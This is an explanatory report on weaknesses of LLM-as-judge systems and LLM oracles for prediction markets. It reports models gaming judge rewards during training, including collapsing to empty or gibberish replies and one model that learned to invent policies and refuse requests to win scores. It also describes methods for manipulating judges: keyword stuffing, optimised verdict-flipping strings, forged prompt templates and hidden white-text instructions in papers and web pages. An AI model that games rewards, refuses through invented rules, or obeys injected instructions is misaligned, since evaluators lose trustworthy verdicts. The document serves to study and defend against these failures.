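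GPT-5.2 took part in both the image experiment and the safety experiment, so model size and training can't explain why its results differed between the two. It changed about one label in ten when shown an irrelevant image. Some of those changes were between labels with similar meanings, of the four available, and would not have shown up in a yes-or-no decision. Xie and Alanwar found the same pattern with star ratings, where a new shuffle changed the written rating of 16–21% of the reviews but hardly any decisions. Testing whether irrelevant text changes a safety judge's individual verdicts would require counting the flips under wrong explanations only, then subtracting those that occur when the judge reads the same prompt twice.

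## How empty or decorated answers earn high scores

Most of the text in the previous experiments had nothing to do with the case. Someone who wants a particular verdict can choose the added text more carefully, and it doesn't have to contain an instruction. It may be enough to add *surface cues*, which are features that usually accompany good work but that an author can add without improving the substance, such as length, a confident tone, citations, the words of the question or the opening phrases of a solution. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the test with the pasta paragraph, name the preference for longer answers as the most notable example.

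### Query words in a passage that doesn't answer the query

A relevance judge rates how well a passage answers a search query. Researchers and search companies use these ratings to compare search engines. Keyword stuffing is an old trick in which a writer fills a web page with words that people search for, whether or not the page answers their questions.

*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, July 2026) tested the trick on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, by inserting the query, in one of eight languages, into passages from a standard 2022 test collection with human ratings. It used two established prompting methods. UMBRELA asks the model for an overall grade of relevance, while Criteria-Based prompting has it rate separate aspects of relevance first. A false positive is a passage the judge rated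 more relevant than people did, and a false negative is one it rated less relevant. The published figures do not separate the two prompting methods.

| Language of the added query | GPT-OSS-20B: false positives | GPT-OSS-20B: false negatives | Qwen3-32B: false positives | Qwen3-32B: false negatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 22% | 3% | 26% | 3% |
| English | 27% | 4% | 38% | 1% |
| Arabic | 28% | 3% | 35% | 2% |
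| Hebrew | 27% | 4% | 34% | 2% |
| Irish | 25% | 4% | 31% | 3% |
| Russian | 30% | 3% | 35% | 2% |
| Swahili | 26% | 4% | 30% | 3% |
| Thai | 30% | 3% | 35% | 2% |
| Vietnamese | 31% | 3% | 36% | 2% |

False positives rose by 3 to 9 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and by 4 to 12 for Qwen3-32B. The paper's text gives different false-positive rates for the unaltered passages, 19% and 23%, which would make each increase three points larger.

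Translating an English query into Thai would not help an attacker against a search engine that only matches words. The language models connected the translation to the original query, so their skill with languages gave the attacker more options. A filter that looks for instructions also tends to miss a repeated query, because the query looks like ordinary content.

Keyword stuffing could also affect an oracle. If a language model chose the pages for the packet on the trade agreement, the blogger could make the tariff post more likely to be chosen by opening it with the market's exact question.

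### Near-empty answers that judges accept as correct

A cue can also win a judge's approval when the reply contains no answer. Many judges check whether a reply to a question matches a reference answer. This should be easier than grading an essay, because the judge's prompt contains the correct answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave such judges ten replies with no content. Four were a blank or a single punctuation mark, and the other six were short phrases, in four languages, that announce a solution without giving one. The questions came from five collections and ranged from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad problems and open questions in many subjects. The general-purpose judges had instructions to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, so the correct acceptance rate was zero.

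| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst combination of reply and question set |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on those and 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

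Acceptance of empty replies varied widely by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an average of 0.7% of them on one collection of general questions and 28.2% on problems from a US mathematics competition. A judge that grades real attempts well can still accept empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders on real attempts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), yet it accepted two thirds of the empty replies.

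An association with quality can't fully explain why judges accept blank answers, because a blank doesn't look like good work. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference answer, instead of comparing the reply. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on primary-school arithmetic and from 54.0% to 0.0% on the competition problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of open-ended questions. The explanation therefore seems to fit mathematics better. Removing the question is also less practical outside mathematics, because a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

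Those judges are now old, and newer ones differ widely. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems with 14 kinds of empty or misleading reply. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single symbol as the reply on 84.7% of the problems, but accepted each of the other kinds on at most 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5%. Testing Qwen3.6-35B with only a few of these replies could easily have missed its one large weakness.

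### Retraining a judge on empty answers

The last two rows of the table show how retraining changed the rate. Zhao and colleagues had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. These sentences typically restate the task and introduce the solution. None of the ten test replies was among these training sentences.

The truncated solutions accounted for only a small part of the average improvement. Ordinary training on 160,000 graded answers had already lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, although part of that drop may be due to a different prompt. Adding the truncated solutions lowered the average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. A 32-billion-parameter judge that received the same training accepted 0.8% on average.

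The retrained judges did less well against replies found by deliberate search. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), a program uses the judge model itself to list likely continuations of a prompt, then keeps those that change the verdict from No to Yes. The search doesn't need examples of successful replies to start from, and it produces short, fairly natural text that a model in training could plausibly write. When the researchers tested strings found on other models against Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge, at least one string worked on 2–10% of the questions, depending on the question set.

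Li and colleagues also retrained judges, and their results show that testing on familiar examples can be misleading. After training on a random sample of the discovered strings, the share of questions on which Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge, accepted at least one familiar string fell from 99.1% to 0.0%. On strings from other model families, the rate was 30.4% before training and 32.3% after. That rate fell, to 10.0%, only when the researchers balanced the training sample across nine kinds of string.

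### When the judge supplies the reward

A model can learn to exploit these weaknesses without anyone searching for them if a judge supplies the reward in *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge accepts an empty phrase and the model happens to produce it, training makes the phrase more frequent, so it earns more reward and is reinforced further.

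Zhao and colleagues began their study after this happened to them while they were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During the run, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the finished model's replies were the same short opener. The judge marked about 90% of the replies as correct.

A more accurate judge can be worse at supplying the reward for training a model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge to recognise correct mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The training raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But when they used this judge to reward a model, the reward jumped after about 450 training steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the model's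 answers later fell steeply. The model had learned to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. In the same set-up, this did not happen with the original, less accurate judge, or with a judge of a different design that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. The latter's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

Why does a model find one weakness and not another? Lyu and colleagues propose a simple measure, which they call exposure:

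exposure = N × p × a

At the start of training, a cue earns N × p × a rewards per step, where N is the number of answers the model writes in each step, p is the share of them that consist of the cue, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a cue that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3 rewards. A cue that appears in 4% of answers with 60% acceptance earns 6.1, so the model should learn it first.

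The model learned to exploit a cue in 12 of 36 training runs with seven judges. In all 12, the first cue it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified that cue in only 6. The researchers had planted the cues in earlier training examples because their small model almost never produced them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers). In three runs without planted cues, the model did not exploit any. The result is therefore evidence about which cue a model finds first, but much weaker evidence about how often models find one in ordinary training.

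All the exploitation occurred on hard questions. The training method compares the answers to a question in groups of eight, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer has the weight

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard questions, which gives an accepted answer a weight of 1.9, and about 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives it a weight of 0.7. An accepted trick therefore changes the model far more on questions where honest attempts usually fail.

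Retraining the judge helps here too. Li and colleagues ran the same training ten times on each of two sets of mathematics questions. With the original judge, five runs on one set and three on the other collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted, but none of the twenty runs with the retrained judge did.

### Benchmarks that a constant reply could win

Companies also use judges to rank chatbots, and a high rank is good publicity. In October 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model" that gave the same reply to every request in three popular rankings. With a version of GPT-4 as the judge, it won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the benchmark's correction for length, while the best verified model at the time won 57.5%. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about level with the best verified model's 82.6, and 9.55 out of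 10 on MT-Bench, where the best had 8.96.

This result is weaker evidence about surface cues than it appears. The researchers first tried constant replies that merely described themselves as accurate, relevant and complete, and these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The winning reply forged parts of the judge's prompt template, so the judge failed to identify which text was the real answer. This makes it similar to the embedded commands in the next section.

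Version 2 of Arena-Hard uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge, compares entries with newer models, has a separate creative writing category and offers a statistical correction for style. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a model can still exploit the benchmark. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with rewards from a judge that reasons before scoring. The trained model scored 89.6% on creative writing with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

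The model had learned to refuse requests. In the 100 replies that the researchers inspected, it consistently invented a policy that prohibited the request, then assessed its own refusal as correct. The replies also imitated the end of an answer, so forged structure again accounts for part of the success. A second version, trained by comparing answers in pairs, won more than 95% of comparisons without the style correction and 90.8% with it. The correction made little difference because length and formatting were not the problem.

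The researchers had not set out to attack Arena-Hard, and GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. The trick also worked on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that served as the reference judge, even after the researchers added rules against this pattern to its prompt. That is less surprising, since the judge that gave the rewards was trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

### Cues that are good evidence

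A judge can reasonably give some weight to cues. Longer answers often cover more, a passage that contains the query's words is more likely to be about the query, and people who cite sources may have checked them. A judge that can't verify an answer would lose information by ignoring these cues.

How well a cue predicts that an answer is right depends on which answers contain it. Suppose that half of a set of answers are right, and that 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones cite a source. An answer with a citation is then right with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Once everyone who writes a wrong answer learns to add a citation, the probability falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44%, which is lower than for an answer picked at random. A judge that still treats a citation as a sign of a right answer will now be misled, although the same inference was sound for the old answers.

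An invariance test can show whether a judge is relying on the cue or on the substance. The judge assesses the same answer with and without the cue, which serves as the harmless edit. If the verdicts differ by more than they would on a rerun, the cue caused the difference. Natural samples can't separate the two influences, because good answers tend to have both the cue and the substance. The relevance study uses this kind of controlled pair, since a repeated query adds nothing to what a passage says about the subject.

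Li and colleagues ran such a test by appending their discovered strings to wrong solutions that the judge had rejected. The mean rate of wrong acceptances was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for the judge that Zhao and colleagues had retrained. These rates are much lower than when a string replaced the whole answer, so a judge is harder to fool when it can see the wrong solution. Omni-Judge's high rate is probably weak evidence about the effect of cues of quality, because most of the strings that fooled it contained formatting marks from chat software.

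The tester has to make sure that the added text doesn't change the substance of the answer. When Li and colleagues ran their search on Omni-Judge itself, it returned 526 strings that the judge accepted, but 491 of them contained the reference answer, so the judge was right to accept those. Citations are harder to test, because a real source, unlike an invented one, gives the reader something to check. A judge that can't look sources up can't tell them apart, so its reliance on citations may be both reasonable and easy to exploit.

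A judge that rejects everything would pass the first test, so the tester also needs pairs that keep the cue and change the substance, for example by correcting the error in a confidently worded answer. Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7-billion-parameter judge did not reject everything. On 500 real answers, its agreement with human graders (kappa 0.90) was almost the same as that of the version trained without the truncated examples (0.91).

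## Instructions hidden in the material being judged

Someone whose text is being judged can include a sentence that tells the judge which verdict to give, without having to make the text look like good work.

### Why a judge may obey the text it reads

Suppose that a trader holds Yes contracts in the market on the trade agreement. The trader edits the encyclopedia article but leaves its facts alone. The edit adds one sentence, in white letters on the white page, which addresses any language model reading the article and directs it to answer Yes. The sentence can reach the verdict in five steps:

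1. The search returns the article because it deals with relations between A and B.
2. The software extracts the text of the page. Many extraction programs copy the characters and discard their colour and size, so the hidden sentence now looks like every other sentence.
3. The software puts the extract into the packet, below the operator's instruction to apply the market's rules.
4. The model reads a single sequence of tokens that contains two instructions, one from the operator and one from the trader.
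5. The model computes the probabilities of Yes and No from the whole sequence. Its developers trained it to do what instructions ask, so a sentence worded as an instruction can make the requested answer more probable.

The trader's sentence only has to raise the probability of Yes above that of No, which it can do without making the model disregard the rules. The newspaper's misleading headline may already have narrowed the gap. The attack can also fail because the sentence never reaches the model. Kota's oracle, for example, passes on only extracted highlights, which may leave the sentence out.

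A language model's design does not separate data from commands, so developers have trained models to give some instructions priority over others. But attackers keep finding wordings that get around each new defence, as Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) note in *Publish to Perish*.

An injected instruction should still be easier to resist than a forged fact. If the trader changes the signing date in the article, even a careful human could be misled. But a bare instruction to answer Yes contains no evidence about the agreement, so a judge that understood its task could disregard it from the wording alone.

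### Who attacks, and with what text

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, distinguish two kinds of attacker. A content author writes the material being judged and can only add text to it. The other kind can change the judge's instructions. In the trade market, anyone who can edit one of the five pages has much the same power as a content author. The operator can change the judge's instructions, and so can an intruder who gets into the operator's system or, on a platform like Delphi, the market's creator.

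The attack text can be fixed or optimised. A person writes a fixed injection once and uses it unchanged on every case. To optimise an injection, a program makes many small changes to a text, measures how each affects the judge's output, keeps the most effective and repeats the process. This requires feedback from the judge or from a similar model, though an injection optimised on a similar model may not work on the judge.

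Al Masoud and colleagues list two works from 2024: a study by Raina and colleagues of how robust language models are as judges, and an attack by Shi and colleagues that makes a judge select the attacker's chosen answer. According to Maloyan and Namiot, Raina's group found judges easier to manipulate when they give a score than when they compare two answers.

In a contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, entrants wrote short essays designed to make several judges disagree about the score. Maloyan and Namiot examined the top entries and found that nearly all the effective ones contained a direct instruction to give a particular score.

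### How often injections succeed

Maloyan and Namiot then ran their own experiment on five judges and four tasks, with 50 cases per task. Two tasks were about which answers people prefer, one was a general chatbot benchmark, and one was code review. They tried a plain fixed instruction, two versions of it that were more elaborate, and an optimised attack.

| Judge | Fixed instruction: success | Fixed instruction: verdict changed | Optimised attack: success |
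|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 29.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 41.2% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 18.5% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 16.9% | 42.9% |

The highest success rate, 73.8%, counts any attack that moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison, whether or not the change favoured the attacker, so it is closer to a flip rate. For the same judge and attack, the study reports that only 35.6% of verdicts changed. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus ran at their default settings, under which a model's answers can vary from run to run, and the published rates do not subtract that variation.

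The numbers are also approximate because the optimised attack's average success rate was 58.6% across the five judges but 60.5% across the four tasks. These averages should agree if they summarise the same trials. The ordering is probably more reliable than the exact rates. The two commercial models resisted better than the three small or medium-sized open ones, and attacks worked less often on code review than on preferences between answers.

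Attacks on the judge's instructions succeeded more often than attacks through the content, by 11.5 to 16.4 percentage points depending on the method. The optimised attack succeeded 68.5% of the time through the instructions and 53.2% through the content. Someone who controls the instructions probably has more power than these figures suggest, because a market creator who wants a Yes can write a one-sided prompt from the start instead of overriding a fair one.

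An attacker who does not know which model will judge the text can prepare the attack on another model. Attacks prepared on one open model succeeded 50.5–62.6% of the time on a different open model, but only 22.4–35.2% on the two commercial models. Maloyan's (2026) PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the same maximum rates of 73.8% and 62.6%, which appear to come from the same experiment rather than a replication.

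#### Comparing two answers

*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025), a second study from the same group, has better controls. It tested two 3-billion-parameter judges on pairs of chatbot answers, with extra text attached to one answer in each pair. An attack counted as successful only if the judge switched its preference to that answer.

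| Text attached to the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| The words of a successful attack, shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Fixed instruction | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimised to improve the judge's stated reasons | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| The 2024 method of Shi and colleagues | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Text optimised directly for the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

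Random text of the same length almost never worked, so added length alone cannot explain the 31–32%. The low rate for shuffled text shows that word order also matters. The first and last rows matter most to an operator, because a judge can look almost perfectly stable when tested with random additions, yet a deliberate search can still succeed in nearly a third of comparisons.

The search relied on the judge's internal probabilities, which outsiders can obtain for an open model but often not for a commercial service. The researchers also did not swap the order of the two answers, so a text that works on the answer shown second might fail on one shown first.

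Fixed instructions changed about 5% of these verdicts, compared with 17–43% in the experiment with five judges. The wording of the instructions, the judges and the tasks all differed, and the studies do not show which difference was responsible. An attack success rate therefore applies only to the combination of attack, judge and task tested.

#### Hidden text in an exam file

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, used questions so easy that a wrong answer would almost certainly come from the injected instruction. They put sums such as 1 + 2 in PDF files and added an instruction to skip the question and give a specified answer. The instruction was either in black text or in white text that a human reader would not see.

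GPT-4o gave the specified wrong answer to the single multiple-choice question every time, whether the instruction was visible or hidden, and even when the instruction named an option that did not exist. DeepSeek-V3 followed all the visible instructions and none of the hidden ones. Three models that reason before answering mostly ignored the hidden text. When the text was visible, OpenAI's o3 still answered correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 followed three of the five wrong instructions.

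DeepSeek-V3 may have resisted the hidden instruction because the text never reached it, rather than because it recognised the instruction as suspicious. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested how several tools read PDFs. ChatGPT and a common extraction program extracted white and tiny text, but Google's Gemini website and a tool that worked from an image of the page did not. If the file reader is what blocked an attack, switching to a different reader could remove the protection even if the model stays the same.

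Guo and colleagues used only four small sets of questions, and had the models answer them rather than grade answers. The experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction that contradicts an answer it clearly knows, but it provides little evidence of how often a grader would do so.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review each submission. Some reviewers ask a chatbot to assess the paper, often against the rules. An author can't know whether this will happen, but can easily hide an instruction to the chatbot in the paper.

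Hidden instructions were in use before they appeared in papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, traces the technique's prominence to March 2023, when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. By December 2024, *Are We There Yet?* (2024) had tested the technique on reviews of papers. It placed text at the end of a paper, where the review software extracted it with the conclusion.

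On 1 July 2025, the Japanese news organisation Nikkei reported that it had found such instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints came from 14 institutions in eight countries and were mostly in computer science, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025). Lin discusses 18. The instructions ranged from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed scheme for the assessment.

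Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that one author withdrew a paper, while another defended the hidden text as protection against "lazy reviewers". Lin rejects the defence that the text was a trap for reviewers who break the rules, because the instructions consistently benefited the authors. This objection is convincing since anyone setting such a trap could simply instruct the chatbot to leave a recognisable mark in the review, without asking for praise.

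Collu and colleagues distinguish three reasons an author might hide instructions in a paper: to get a favourable review, to make a chatbot refuse to review it, and to prove that a reviewer used a chatbot. All three rely on the same weakness, but only the first is an attempt to get an undeserved verdict.

#### Did the instructions work?

Collu and colleagues tried an instruction from one of the preprints on two papers that a conference had rejected. GPT-4o reviewed each paper five times with the instruction and five times without it. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The reviews still listed weaknesses, which the instruction had forbidden.

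The same researchers then wrote stronger instructions and added them to 26 rejected papers. The instructions generally worked on GPT-4o and o3. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, their success depended heavily on whether the formatting suited the model, but an author who did not know which model the reviewer used could include several versions.

Keuper ran a much larger test on 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The injection was a short statement that the paper was very good or very bad, with a request for matching scores. The table shows the share of papers rated at least "borderline accept" and the share of ratings that were not on the conference's scale. Of the human reviewers' ratings, 43% were "borderline accept" or higher.

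| Model | No injection | Favourable injection | Unfavourable injection | Invalid ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
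| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

The favourable injection made GPT-5-mini accept essentially all of the 46% of papers it would otherwise have rejected. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every paper with the favourable injection, but it already accepted 94% without it, so the injection can have changed the outcome for only 6%. The unfavourable injection better measures how far the injected text controlled Gemini, since it reduced acceptance from 94% to 0%.

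This generosity also helps to explain the weak result with the real preprint, because GPT-4o's ratings of 8 or more had little room to rise. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had the same problem in its test on rejected papers, whose unaltered scores were already above the acceptance threshold. The paper suggests that authors had improved their work after it was rejected and posted only the stronger papers.

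Placement may matter too. Keuper put the injection directly before the paper in the prompt, where the model could easily mistake it for the reviewer's own request. An instruction in the middle of a paper may have less influence, and one at the end may never reach the model. *Beyond Imitation* notes that one review system often cuts off the conclusion to save space, so the researchers had to add the injected text to the model's input themselves.

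If injections work because models follow instructions, a model that follows instructions badly should be harder to attack. The last four rows of the table partly support this explanation. The three models that barely reacted to either injection also gave invalid ratings more than half the time, despite the operator's explicit instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits less well, because it also gave many invalid ratings but reacted strongly to the unfavourable text. The pattern doesn't prove the explanation, because a weak model may instead lose track of anything it read before a long paper.

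#### Rules and retractions

Conferences responded by treating the hidden text as misconduct, whether or not it worked. A 2025 statement from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, compares the author to someone who offers a reviewer a bribe (quoted in Willison, 2025). The offer is misconduct even though the reviewer has no right to accept it. The statement explicitly permits hidden text meant to detect the use of a language model.

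For its 2026 conference, ICLR instead treats a hidden instruction as attempted collusion. If a reviewer then submits the positive review that the model wrote, the conference holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. South Korean guidelines also ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). None of these bans covers manipulation without instructions, such as rewording an abstract. In an experiment in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026), rewording abstracts raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by 1.31 points out of 10.

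The practice has continued, and some hidden instructions have reached published articles. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from a biomechanics journal in November 2026, after its authors confirmed that they had hidden an instruction in the revised manuscript. The instruction was in the data availability statement, which few people read closely.

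Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case, in which the researcher Nick Brown found an instruction inside a figure in a preprint. The letters were tiny and exactly matched the colour of the graph. Brown found them by searching the file for a word that such instructions often contain. The journal's version did not include the instruction.

#### Organisers use the same trick

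In 2026, conference organisers began to hide instructions of their own. ICML had offered reviewers two policies. Policy A forbade all use of language models, and Policy B allowed their use for understanding a paper and polishing a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own account, describes how they checked compliance with Policy A.

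The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the PDF for a language model to include both phrases in its review. The dictionary allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right two by accident. The organisers estimated the probability of one or more false accusations among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

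The check flagged 795 reviews (about 1% of the total) by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers (about 2% of submissions) belonging to 398 of those reviewers. The other 108 had no active submission tied to their reviewing duties.

These figures are a minimum, because the method mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the result without editing it, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under Policy A admitted using a language model in an anonymous survey after the reviews. That could include minor uses that leave no trace in the text, and people who answered the survey may differ from those who didn't.

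NeurIPS, a third large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The hidden text misled at least one honest reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, who saw it because he sometimes converts PDFs to another format. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, but withdrew the objection after finding one in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Auer and other critics object that the method treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

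### Current models and tests of agents

Most of the judges in these experiments are now old, but ICML's organisers tested frontier models shortly before the 2026 submission deadline. Most of the models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Some of the failures to follow it may have happened because the model's file reader missed the text.

That rate does not directly predict how often attacks on a verdict succeed. Including two odd phrases in a review is harmless, and the review can still be honest. An instruction to answer a sum incorrectly contradicts the task, and o3 ignored it in 2025 even when it was visible. A demand for a higher score falls between these cases because it conflicts with honest assessment but asks for a score the judge could legitimately give. ICML's result does show that most frontier models in 2026 still read hidden text and did not treat it as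 mere data.

Developers test resistance to prompt injection mostly on *agents*, models that use tools such as a web browser or an email account. The attacker writes text intended to make the agent do something its user did not request, such as send private data to a stranger. Maloyan ran a test of this kind with 847 scenarios, and attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time on average before defences were added.

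A successful injection in such a test usually leaves a visible trace, because sending the data was not part of the user's task. An injected judge still outputs a Yes or a No, as expected, so a safeguard that blocks unexpected actions would not stop it. An agent also has to carry out the unwanted action, sometimes over several steps, while a small change in score can flip the verdict of a judge near its cutoff. For both reasons, a model that resists injection well as an agent may resist it less well as a judge.

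Other differences make a judge harder to attack than an agent. An agent may read hundreds of pages during a long task, and a single successful injection can be enough. A judge with a fixed packet reads less, and someone who hides instructions in a paper usually gets no feedback on failed attempts. But they can test those instructions beforehand on the same public models that reviewers use. If an oracle's model and prompt are public, a trader can test on an almost exact copy of the oracle and has to guess only which other pages it will retrieve.

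An agent's score is therefore useful for ruling models out. A model that readily obeys instructions on web pages is a poor choice for an oracle, but a good score does not establish that a model's verdicts will withstand injections. Establishing that requires a test on the judge's own task, using cases whose correct verdict is known. Each case is run with an injection that asks for the opposite verdict, and again without the injection.

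## How language models settle prediction markets

To settle a prediction market with a language model, someone writes the rule, chooses the model and its prompt, and gathers evidence. The model then answers, and a program pays the winners. Text that should not affect the result can enter at every step.

### From the rule to the payout

Suppose someone opens the trade agreement market on Delphi, which the AI company Gensyn launched in April 2026. The creator writes a question and two to twenty possible outcomes, the range Gensyn allows. If the rule requires A and B to "reach" an agreement and doesn't mention signatures, the press release of 29 June is an argument for Yes, because it announces the end of negotiations.

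Some platforms can also add to a market's rules after people have placed bets. Polymarket's clarifications must not change the question's basic intent, but traders may disagree about whether they do. In *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, Cross describes a $175 million market on MicroStrategy's bitcoin holdings. One trader claims to have lost $500,000 when Polymarket rewrote the conditions after a regulatory filing had confirmed a sale before the deadline.

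Next, the creator picks a model from a list and writes its prompt. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes templates for six subject areas, with places for definitions, sources, criteria and edge cases. The creator fills these in, so the prompt can include slanted instructions. In the trade market, an instruction to rely on newspaper headlines would favour Yes without containing anything false.

The evidence comes from a web search or from the market's creator. A search might return all five pages, including the blogger's irrelevant post and the encyclopedia article that a trader may have edited. In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, tested an oracle that collects the full text of each cited page instead of short excerpts. The full text gives the model more detail, but it can also include hidden instructions that an excerpt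 might have left out.

The model then applies the prompt to the evidence. If the answer looks doubtful, some systems run the model again and include comments on its last attempt. UMA, which runs Polymarket's optimistic oracle, has tested a bot of this kind. In the design that UMA (2025) published that July, a checking program can reject an answer and add the reasons to the next prompt.

The last step before payment can be manual. On the test version of Delphi, the market's creator pastes the model's response into a form and selects the outcome it indicates, according to *Settling a Market* in Gensyn's documentation. The creator could paste an edited response or one from a different run, although the market's page shows the pasted text for anyone to review. If the creator does nothing for 24 hours, all traders get their money back.

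### Hall's case for fixing the model and the prompt

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants prediction-market platforms to commit to a language model and prompt before anyone bets. Hall's a16z crypto article, *When prediction markets fail*, starts with markets whose resolution angered traders. Settling one of them, on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, required choosing between the official result and credible reports of fraud.

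The contract would also name the exact version of the model and the sources it may use, so that traders could read the terms before deciding whether to trade.

Hall sees advantages beyond preventing late rule changes. The model owns no contracts and can't take a bribe, and its weights are fixed. An attacker therefore has to corrupt the sources the model reads or plant material in its training data long beforehand. Hall considers either attack more costly and less certain to work than bribing a voter or editing a map.

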